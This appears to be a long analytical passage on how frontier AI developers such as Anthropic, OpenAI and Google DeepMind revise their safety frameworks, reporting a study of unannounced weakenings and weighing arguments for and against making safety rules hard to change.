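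Even then, a developer may eventually reach a stage where the evidence is still disputed and the only safeguard left is to stop. It can then stop, declare that the threshold hasn't been crossed, or change the rule. Anthropic changed the rule in February 2026, before it had declared either of its higher thresholds crossed.

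## How developers have rewritten their thresholds and safeguards

Developers often rewrite their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists nineteen revisions by seven of the twelve developers that have published a framework. Anthropic made eight, xAI four and Google DeepMind three. Outsiders who want to know what changed usually have to start from the developer's own account.

### Who can change a framework

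Anthropic's board must approve a revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, can recommend updates to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's top leadership may reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Neither company has to ask a regulator or the people who relied on the old text.

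Outsiders may not even know who does the work behind these decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Developers also differ in what they publish about their revisions. Anthropic has released a redline (a copy of the text with every edit marked) for five of its eight revisions. Google DeepMind explained two revisions in announcement posts and listed the changes for a third inside the document. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have each revised their framework once and added a list of changes to the new version. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

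Two sets of rules now require developers to disclose changes to their frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text with a justification within thirty days, though the law doesn't define the phrase. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer could meet California's deadline and still act on a new text before the public had seen it. Thirty days can be long enough for a whole release decision, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

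Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which had reached its fourth version by July 2026. The company published a list of the changes between versions but withdrew the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the list against them.

Developers sometimes replace a file without giving the new text a version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only corrected typing errors, links or formatting. Meta's replacement in March 2025 was more serious because it deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers. The framework therefore no longer covered models that equalled the most capable existing ones without exceeding them. Both the old and new texts were labelled "version 1.1".

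### How Zhu measured undisclosed change

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how much of a revision readers could learn about from the developer's own account. The study covers 43 framework files, including replacements without a new version number, and nine related documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework. Zhu compared the old and new texts in full for twelve of the nineteen revisions. The other seven were the five with redlines, plus Anthropic's March 2025 revision and Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision.

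In Zhu's analysis, a commitment is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. "We must", "we aim to" and "we may" all count, at different strengths. So does a description such as "we test every model", because in a policy document it states a standing practice. Zhu matched each commitment in an older version with its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it. Zhu classed commitments as relocated if they survived only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations, and also recorded entirely new ones.

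A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who must act, what the developer must disclose, or what must follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making clear what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes in a revision, and *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*, the silent revision rate has two forms:

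strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Zhu found 42 material changes in OpenAI's April 2025 revision and judged 18 of them announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent. The share of unannounced changes is 57 per cent (24/42) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 24 per cent (10/42) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

### What the accounts left out

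Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate for these changes was 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. Roughly a third of the changes were partially announced. For instance, a developer might report that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which requirements it had changed. The table gives Zhu's figures for each revision. The last column shows the share of changed commitments, excluding new ones, that the developer weakened, removed or relocated.

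| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
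| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Longer explanations did not reliably reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, yet two thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words about its April 2026 revision, which had the lowest share of silent changes among the eight revisions on the same reading. Listing more separate changes seemed to reduce the share somewhat, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

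A redline solves most of the problem. Zhu checked this by tracing one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 of the RSP to version 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked. A reader with only Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of the five on the strict reading. But a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, and Anthropic did not provide one for its largest revision, in February 2026.

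The changes mostly loosened the frameworks. Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 75 per cent of them. That percentage excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, weakenings would be just under half of all material changes.

Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. If partial announcements count as silent, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. If they don't, the gap almost disappears, at 33 per cent and 30 per cent. Developers were about as likely to mention the area of a weakening as the area of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened something. In its April 2026 revision, for example, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none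 of its six weakenings.

### How far to trust the figures

The most serious limitation is that no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu, who had designed the codebook and held the hypothesis being tested, then settled the doubtful cases. Other runs of Claude models checked the results. Every automated coder was therefore an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's own two revisions account for about two fifths of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

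Two of the Claude models recoded a sample of fifty entries from scratch. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less about whether the developer had announced them. Their scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both are below 0.667, the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions.

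The lenient rate is particularly sensitive to such judgments. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the entries where the automated runs had disagreed with the existing codes, mainly because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. In the sample of fifty, the two models' coding gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent from Zhu's. The claim that developers leave a large share of changes unclear therefore seems fairly safe, but the exact share is uncertain.

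The finding that developers are quieter about weakenings is less secure. Zhu's significance test for it (*p* = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes within one revision share an author and a changelog. Zhu avoided this problem when comparing types of account, but not in this test. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which is some reassurance, but four of the revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings each.

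The label "weakened" is also broad, because Zhu applied it to any commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75 to 70 per cent. Meta's rule for models that pass its "high" risk threshold is one of these mixed cases. Meta changed the rule's heading from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change openly, but the new text still forbids release unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack.

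### Four rewritten promises

Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI research in 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later, in version 3.0, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". It now required that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress was accelerating substantially "from historical rates".

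Zhu treats the loss of the figure as a weakening, even though "e.g. 2x" was only an example and, under Zhu's own codebook, lists introduced by "e.g." are generally non-binding illustrations. Readers could still tell from the example roughly how large a speed-up Google DeepMind had in mind, and from the dates what to compare it with. Now nobody can show from the wording alone that the company has passed the threshold.

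The removal of "can" may matter more. Under the older wording, a model could reach the threshold because of what it was able to do, before anyone had put it to use. The newer wording requires the speed-up to have already happened, so the threshold no longer gives early warning.

Other developers have also dropped numerical thresholds. In June 2026, xAI removed a requirement that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, without publishing an explanation. It replaced the figure with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable. Before February 2026, Anthropic fully assessed a model when its "effective compute" had grown fourfold or after six months of improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. This schedule is easier to check,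 but if progress speeds up, models can improve more between reports.

In the same February 2026 revision, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with a single one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. According to GovAI, the lower of the old thresholds was a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The higher was a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which Anthropic had interpreted as two years of progress in one.

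In effect, Anthropic kept the higher threshold and dropped the lower one. It had promised that when a model reached the lower threshold, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" at the new threshold, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job without doubling the pace of progress no longer triggers anything under this threshold. Anthropic revised the wording again in April and, judging from the changelog of its compliance framework, in July. The changelog also shows that Anthropic changed the corresponding threshold in that framework, which is a legal document, to match the voluntary one.

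The February 2026 revision also turned one of Anthropic's commitments into a recommendation. The older policy required more than ASL-3 security once models became capable enough. The next level, which corresponds to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now lists this level only among the measures it recommends to the whole industry, which it will "strive to advance". It did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic argues that such costly measures make sense only if its rivals adopt them too, and that it had been "overly rigid" to set out safeguards for distant capability levels.

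Anthropic explained this shift and the removal of its pause commitment at length, but it was less clear about some smaller changes. Its earlier policy included plans for security audits, which Anthropic expected to cover independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by well-known outside experts. After the revision, only a more general statement about independent review remained, in the compliance framework. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account that connected this statement to the earlier audit plans. Anthropic also did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

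OpenAI's document still covers outside testing but no longer requires it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Under the 2025 version, it works with outside evaluators only "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. OpenAI does still use outside testers, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. But outsiders who think it should have allowed testing of a particular model can no longer point to a promise, so they can only dispute OpenAI's judgment.

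### Edits close to a release

In May 2025, Anthropic changed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its RSP, which is dated 14 May in Zhu's list. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. Anthropic disclosed the change in a published redline, but it was changing a standard that it was about to have to meet.

Such timing can have an innocent explanation. A security team may discover that a requirement is unclear or impractical only when applying it to a real system, just before a release. But a developer that could not meet the old requirement in time would also edit it just before a release. To distinguish the two cases, an outsider would have to know when the staff first noticed the problem and whether the company could have met the old requirement.

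In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after judging, mainly from a staff survey, that the model was below the lower research threshold, and then abolished that threshold. The company wrote that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Changing a rule early has the advantage that the developer does not have to break it later. But a developer may be most tempted to change a rule when it can see that the rule will soon apply.

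### OpenAI's framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document" and replaced it on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new version has a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

OpenAI said it revised its framework because it expected models that could cause severe harm to arrive soon, so it needed safeguards as well as measurements. It also said that it was releasing models more often, which made slow, expensive tests impractical, and that it had learned from the past year's work on its own and other developers' frameworks. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had not affected its decisions in practice. It began to track AI self-improvement as a separate danger, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects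 for further research, partly because it could not study them properly without classified information.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In 2025 OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also argued that society had to deal with many of the risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from responding too. When asked, OpenAI's own model o3 called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended that persuasion return at least as a subject for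 research.

Of the 41 commitments that Zhu traced from the first version, 30 became weaker and only 2 became stronger. Yet *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the new version "clearly better", partly because OpenAI now dealt seriously with the danger of misaligned models inside the company. It also criticized OpenAI for not specifying how confident it had to be in its safeguards, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". These judgments are compatible, because a framework can be better designed and address more important risks while giving outsiders less to hold the company to.

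On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework again. It wrote that recent progress required an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that the updated version would combine its new safeguards for training and deployment. The immediate causes it gave were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Constantin, reporting the announcement, wrote that most of the framework dated from December 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu's comparison, in which the 2025 revision left only 9 of the 41 original commitments materially unchanged.

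OpenAI had not completed the rewrite when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The announcement linked to the April 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework, which indicates that version 2 was still in force. OpenAI had also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, but it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

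In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. It released its first Critical model without doing so. This was not clearly a breach, because "expect" is weaker than "will", but it left OpenAI applying a framework that it had expected to update by then.

No new version appears to have followed. In late September, OpenAI set out guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development, training without live internet access, and monitoring of all internal use of models with tools.

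These practices go well beyond the 2025 text in several respects. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in practice without updating its written rules. In the short term, that is better for safety than loosening the rules to fit what the company wants to do, which is the usual worry. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post more easily than one in its framework, and it is less clear that SB 53 would hold the company to it.

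### Telling learning from convenience

Developers almost always present a revised rule as an improvement, and sometimes it is one. Counting the revisions that weaken rules cannot show whether they are improvements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks before anyone had tried to follow one, so if they promised too much, learning honestly from experience would also lead them mostly to weaken their rules.

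Gaps in a changelog do not prove bad faith. Zhu considers an explanation based on Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which specialised staff each saw only part of what their organisation was doing. The people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and may not notice every commitment that changed as a result. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are less complete about weakened commitments. To explain that, Zhu draws on research about organisations that show outsiders a formal structure at odds with what they do. Zhu does not claim that developers meant to hide anything, since the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the difference in completeness appears only in partial announcements.

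A more useful question is whether a developer's reason would still justify the change if the old rule had been easy to follow. In 2024, Anthropic extended the time allowed between rounds of tests from three months to six. Its reason would still justify the change fairly well, because rushed tests are less informative. Microsoft's reason for changing its review schedule is weaker. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires a review at least once a year, but allows more. Microsoft gave no sign of having learned that the extra discussion was useless, and the legal minimum seems to have led it to lower its voluntary standard.

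Some revisions fit neither description. When Anthropic moved the higher security level to its recommendations, it argued that the level was too costly to adopt alone while competitors did not, rather than that it had proved unnecessary. Outsiders can examine this argument by looking at what rivals do and what the security would cost. GovAI found it largely persuasive and preferred an openly weaker promise to one that Anthropic would not keep, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

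The text of a revised threshold is also evidence, because a developer that has learned to measure a danger better should be able to write a threshold at least as easy to check as the old one. Anthropic's revised research threshold partly meets this standard. It contains a number and, since April, has specified what the number measures, but the company gave up the lower threshold, which provided earlier warning. Google DeepMind's revised threshold does not meet the standard, because it no longer includes a rough number or a dated baseline.

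Outsiders could judge revisions more easily if developers kept the old version in force for models already in testing. A revision could not then help a release that was already close, so its timing would be much less suspicious. Anthropic's and OpenAI's procedures do not require this delay, and Anthropic can put a new version into effect the day it publishes it.

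## Reasons for and against making safety rules hard to change

Most of the changes Zhu traced in developers' frameworks loosened existing commitments, and developers could make them without asking anyone outside the company. Whether this is a defect depends on how hard safety rules should be to change. Four arguments favour making them hard to change: time inconsistency, commercial pressure on judgement, other people's need to plan, and the danger of gradual loosening. These arguments start from different premises, so refuting one does not refute the others. Karnofsky makes the fullest case against rigid rules.

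### Why the best plan changes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available action each time than by following a rule. In one of their examples, the government would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but once people have built some, it will want to protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for dams. If everyone had been sure that the government would refuse, nobody would have built, and there would have been no houses to protect. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which the plan that is best to announce in advance is no longer best for the planner when the time comes to act.

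A release decision can work the same way. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer with a rule about filters, will finish a new model in the autumn that is worth 20 units to society. Staff can build adequate filters over the summer at a loss of 2 units, but they have other priorities and will do so only if they expect the launch to be delayed otherwise. Releasing the model without the filters would do 6 units of harm, and holding it back until the filters were ready would lose 10 units.

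If the staff are sure that Larch will keep its rule, they build the filters, the model comes out on time and society gets 20 − 2 = 18 units. If they expect Larch to decide on the merits in the autumn, they can predict that it will release the model even without filters, because release would then be worth 20 − 6 = 14 and delay 20 − 10 = 10. So they carry on with their other work, and society gets 14. Larch does better if it cannot reconsider, and it never has to delay the release.

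In symbols, let *x* be the safeguard work that staff do beforehand, *k* the strictness with which Larch will treat missing safeguards, and *S* the value to society. By the autumn nobody can change *x*, so Larch chooses *k* where

∂*S*/∂*k* = 0.

The best rule to announce beforehand also takes account of how expected strictness affects the work:

∂*S*/∂*k* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*k*) = 0.

This is a simplified form of Kydland and Prescott's two-period result. The two conditions match only if staff ignore how strict Larch will be, or if their work does not affect the outcome.

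The figures in this example are values to society, and Larch's autumn decision is correct given what has already happened, so Larch is neither greedy nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about governments, where the problem is that nothing makes later decision-makers consider how people's expectations of them shaped earlier choices.

An order from the chief executive to build the filters would solve the problem if the staff carried it out, just as a law against building on the flood plain would. But the staff have other orders to follow, and they may give this one low priority if they expect no consequences for missing the deadline.

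A more serious problem is that the staff may try and fail. If they fail and Larch keeps its rule, it loses 2 units on the attempt and 10 from the delay, which leaves 8. If *q* is the chance of success, the firm rule is worth 18*q* + 8(1 − *q*), which exceeds 14 only when *q* is above 60 per cent. With these figures, a rule that demands something the staff probably cannot build is worse than having no rule.

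### Error, prediction and gradual loosening

Kydland and Prescott assume that the decision-maker judges each situation correctly, but the argument from commercial pressure depends on the developer sometimes judging wrongly. A developer earns money by releasing models, so its mistakes about safety are likely to favour release. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors supports this premise.

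In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compares rules with judgement by asking which makes fewer mistakes over many cases. A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand is better than one that makes ten, even if each of the six looks like an obvious injustice at the time. Someone may also reasonably bind herself to a rule because she fears that she underestimates how often she is wrong. Schauer doesn't think that rules always lead to fewer mistakes, since the result depends on the institution and the people in it. Nobody has counted how many mistakes AI developers make when they follow rules or when they use their judgement.

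People outside the release decision, such as job applicants and legislators, also need to know what a developer will do. Rules that are hard to change make this easier to predict. Schauer accepts this benefit but considers it overrated. *Playing By the Rules* (DeCew, 1994), a review of Schauer's book of the same name, gives one reason, which is that people can also predict a decision-maker who takes rules seriously but sometimes revises them. Reliability also comes in degrees. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that abandons its plans with a fixed probability known to the public, with full commitment at one extreme and full discretion at the other.

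However, how likely a developer is to keep its word will probably change over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a government's aims can change with its personnel, and that the gains from breaking a promise may come to outweigh the damage to its reputation. Both points also apply to companies. A new chief executive may not share the founders' aims, and the bad press that would deter a small company may seem minor once a single release is worth billions. If so, good intentions and concern for reputation will not keep a developer predictable for long, and it will need a procedure that its leaders cannot easily change.

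The remaining argument for making rules hard to change is that small revisions can add up to a large loosening. Suppose that Larch lowers its filter standard from 99 attacks stopped out of 100 to 98, then keeps lowering it one point at a time. The board compares each text only with the one before, and the staff have a sensible reason for each one-point change. After ten revisions the standard is 89, and 11 attacks in 100 may get through instead of 1, though the board never voted on an increase of that size.

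This argument assumes that reviewers use the latest version as their baseline. They could instead compare every proposal with the original and ask whether the total change looks justified. That would deal with much of the problem without making any single revision harder. But the original is a good baseline only if its authors knew what they were doing, which Karnofsky disputes.

### When a rule stops working as a rule

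Schauer explains why a developer cannot keep the benefits of a rule while setting it aside whenever it seems mistaken. Every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is a rough substitute for responsibility, so it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. In Schauer's sense, an official follows this rule only by applying the age limit even when it seems to give the wrong answer. An official with authority to set the limit aside whenever that would better serve its purpose is treating it as a rule of thumb and judging for themselves whether each driver is responsible.

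Larch's requirement that its filters stop 99 out of 100 attacks is meant to keep novices from making nerve agents. Suppose the filters stop only 95, but Larch thinks banning suspicious accounts makes up for the difference. If Larch may release the model whenever it believes the requirement's purpose has been met, it will release the same models it would have released without the requirement. The requirement can change what Larch does only when it conflicts with Larch's own judgement.

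A developer still need not follow its rules when doing so would be disastrous. Schauer thinks American law mostly treats rules as presumptions, which officials follow unless they have a very strong reason not to. Officials look briefly at the wider circumstances but do not reconsider the whole question each time. The philosopher Gerald Postema objected that this amounts to weighing the value of having a rule along with everything else. Schauer replied that the two differ in who sets the rule's weight. Under a presumption, the decision-maker cannot reduce that weight to nothing when the rule seems pointless in a particular case. A developer therefore does not create a presumption just by saying it gives its framework "great weight". It would also have to set the burden of proof beforehand and prevent the release team from lowering it.

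A rule can also bind when nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logical framework for legal rules of this kind. An unforeseen emergency can therefore justify an exception without showing that there was never a rule.

The wording of a rule matters more. Schauer's theory needs rules with a core meaning that people can recognise without consulting the rule's purpose. DeCew doubts that this meaning will always be uncontroversial, and asks whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller blades and baby carriages. Many capability thresholds are at least as open to dispute. A threshold defined by the word "significantly" constrains a developer much less than one defined by the number 99, even if both are hard to change.

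Schauer also believes that rules have little or no role when the same decision-maker writes and applies them. He thinks they work mainly by dividing power. For example, Congress may not raise the minimum age for senators from 30 to 35, even if it has good reason to think 35 would be better. A safety framework is weak by this measure because the developer writes the rules it must follow. The obvious remedy within a company is to have one group decide on releases and a different group hold the power to revise the rules.

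### When departing pays

Schauer suggests a way to discourage people from departing from a rule without punishing those who turn out to have been right. The authority imposes no penalty if the departure proves to have been for the best, but a very severe one if it proves mistaken. A sensible person would then depart from the rule only when nearly certain that doing so was for the best.

The same reasoning applies when a wrong departure from a rule does more harm than a right one does good. Suppose a right departure gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 10. If *r* is the probability that a departure is right, departing is worthwhile on average when *r* > 10(1 − *r*), so *r* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, which would be an impressive record in most fields, ten departures would on average gain 8 units and lose 20.

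Lost trust raises the required value of *r*. If every departure, right or wrong, also loses half a unit because outsiders rely less on the developer afterwards, *r* must exceed 10.5/11, or about 95 per cent. If the loss is a full unit, it cancels the gain from a right departure, so departing never produces a net gain.

The 91 per cent is the share of departures that turn out to be right, not the accuracy of the developer's judgement. Suppose the rule is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the developer can tell whether it is wrong 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the rule is wrong 50 times. The developer notices 45 of these and gains 45 units, but it also misjudges 95 of the 950 cases in which the rule is right and loses 950 units. Only 45 of its 140 departures, or 32 per cent, are right.

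If the rule is wrong in 80 per cent of cases, the same developer gains 720 units from correct departures and loses only 200 from mistaken ones. The table shows how accurate the developer must be for the gains from departures to exceed the losses.

| How often the rule is wrong | Accuracy needed | Accuracy needed if each departure also costs half a unit of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
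| 20% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| 80% | 71.4% | 84.0% |

If a developer's rule is good, the developer should therefore almost never trust its own judgment that a case is special. That judgment is often worth trusting when the rule is bad, but a developer that knows its rule is usually wrong would do better to revise it than to keep making exceptions.

The ten-to-one ratio is only an assumption, and it will not suit every part of a framework. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, for example, the delay could do little harm or good. If a wrong departure does no more harm than a right one does good, any *r* above 50 per cent is enough. This is a reason to make the few provisions that guard against catastrophe harder to change than deadlines and paperwork.

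### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Karnofsky (2024) thinks early safety rules are likely to be wrong often. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* compares the first frameworks to early versions of software, which a company releases, tries out and improves. He thinks researchers might need decades to understand AI's risks as well as engineers understand those of nuclear power. Until then, he argues, the likely alternative to a rough commitment is no commitment at all. He wants companies to revise their frameworks more often, and suggests that critics check whether companies are resolving the open questions they have listed.

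Karnofsky's account of the February 2026 rewrite develops the argument from his experience at Anthropic. A rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but it makes the right action harder if they did not. The work a commitment creates often falls to the employees who care most about safety, so a badly chosen requirement takes them away from more useful projects. Employees who find a requirement unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. And if a rule is very burdensome but improves safety only modestly, people may turn against safety measures in general. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to seek the most risk reduction for each unit of business pain. He says this is because he thinks it will reduce risk further, not because he values business goals for their own sake.

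Making safety rules hard to change can also lead companies to make fewer or weaker commitments in the first place. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. Similarly, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992) that policymakers hold back from strong exchange-rate commitments because abandoning a strong commitment does them more harm.

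Karnofsky wants safety policies to remain somewhat hard to revise. He began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year, which he cites against the complaint that Anthropic can change its policy at any time. He would like revision to be less difficult than that, with the difficulty falling on poorly justified changes to good policies rather than on every revision equally. Few people would disagree, but a procedure is not enough to identify poorly justified changes, so someone has to be responsible for judging them.

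Karnofsky's evidence comes from three efforts inside Anthropic, one of which, protection against jailbreaks, he counts as a partial success. Researchers prioritized better classifiers largely because of the ASL-3 standard. Other departments then had to fit the classifiers into live products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies ran the classifiers too. These departments had different managers and priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal that the leadership publicly supported. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as robust, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

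Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It helped by leading Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, but it also drew attention to a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to copy out a model's weights. He worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data.

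Preparation for ASL-4, the next level, went badly. The goals were so daunting and abstract that the earlier urgency disappeared. Karnofsky thought the company could either pursue long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements did not apply soon. The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people assessing risk.

From this he concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile if circumstances change. He compares this to running, where he gets a better five-kilometre time by trying to beat his own record than the world record. He also thinks the old policy influenced people mostly because they wanted to avoid embarrassment and internal friction, rather than because of the threat of a pause. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, people who proposed changes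 to them were often told that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that would increase risk, but did not forbid them.

All of this comes from one participant, who was defending a change he had led. In his 2024 essay, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved under a softer policy. The company did its work on jailbreaks while it still faced the threat of delay under the policy, so the success of that work does not show that embarrassment alone would have been enough.

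The evidence is also stronger against unachievable goals than against firm ones. A developer could make only the goals it expects to reach hard to loosen. Karnofsky would answer that developers often can't tell in advance which goals they can reach. In the Larch example, a firm rule was worthwhile if the staff had a better than 60 per cent chance of finishing in time. Anthropic finished its jailbreak protections, but Karnofsky saw no realistic way to meet the ASL-4 goals in time. His three cases fit the view that a firm deadline helps if people can meet it but otherwise distorts their work.

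### Designs between the extremes

A developer can make its safety rules harder to loosen than to tighten. It could, for instance, let its safety officer tighten a rule alone but require a two-thirds vote of the board to loosen one. This would catch much gradual loosening, as well as changes made for convenience. Loosening needs the closer check because a company gains freedom when it narrows the rules it writes for itself. Ordinarily, people see narrowing a rule as a smaller claim to authority than extending it. Schauer notes, for example, that an official who admits a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less power than one who extends the ban to bears.

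Someone has to decide whether each revision tightens or loosens a rule, which is difficult because many do both. A company may also hesitate to adopt a stricter rule that would be hard to reverse, for the reason Cukierman and colleagues give. It could reduce this problem by adopting new restrictions for a trial period, after which they would lapse unless renewed.

If a company had to keep its old rules in force for models already in testing, it could not lower a standard in the last week before release because it was about to miss it. It could still loosen the rules between models, with the next one in mind. It would also have to follow a requirement that its engineers had just found to be badly written, which would cause a delay or some pointless work.

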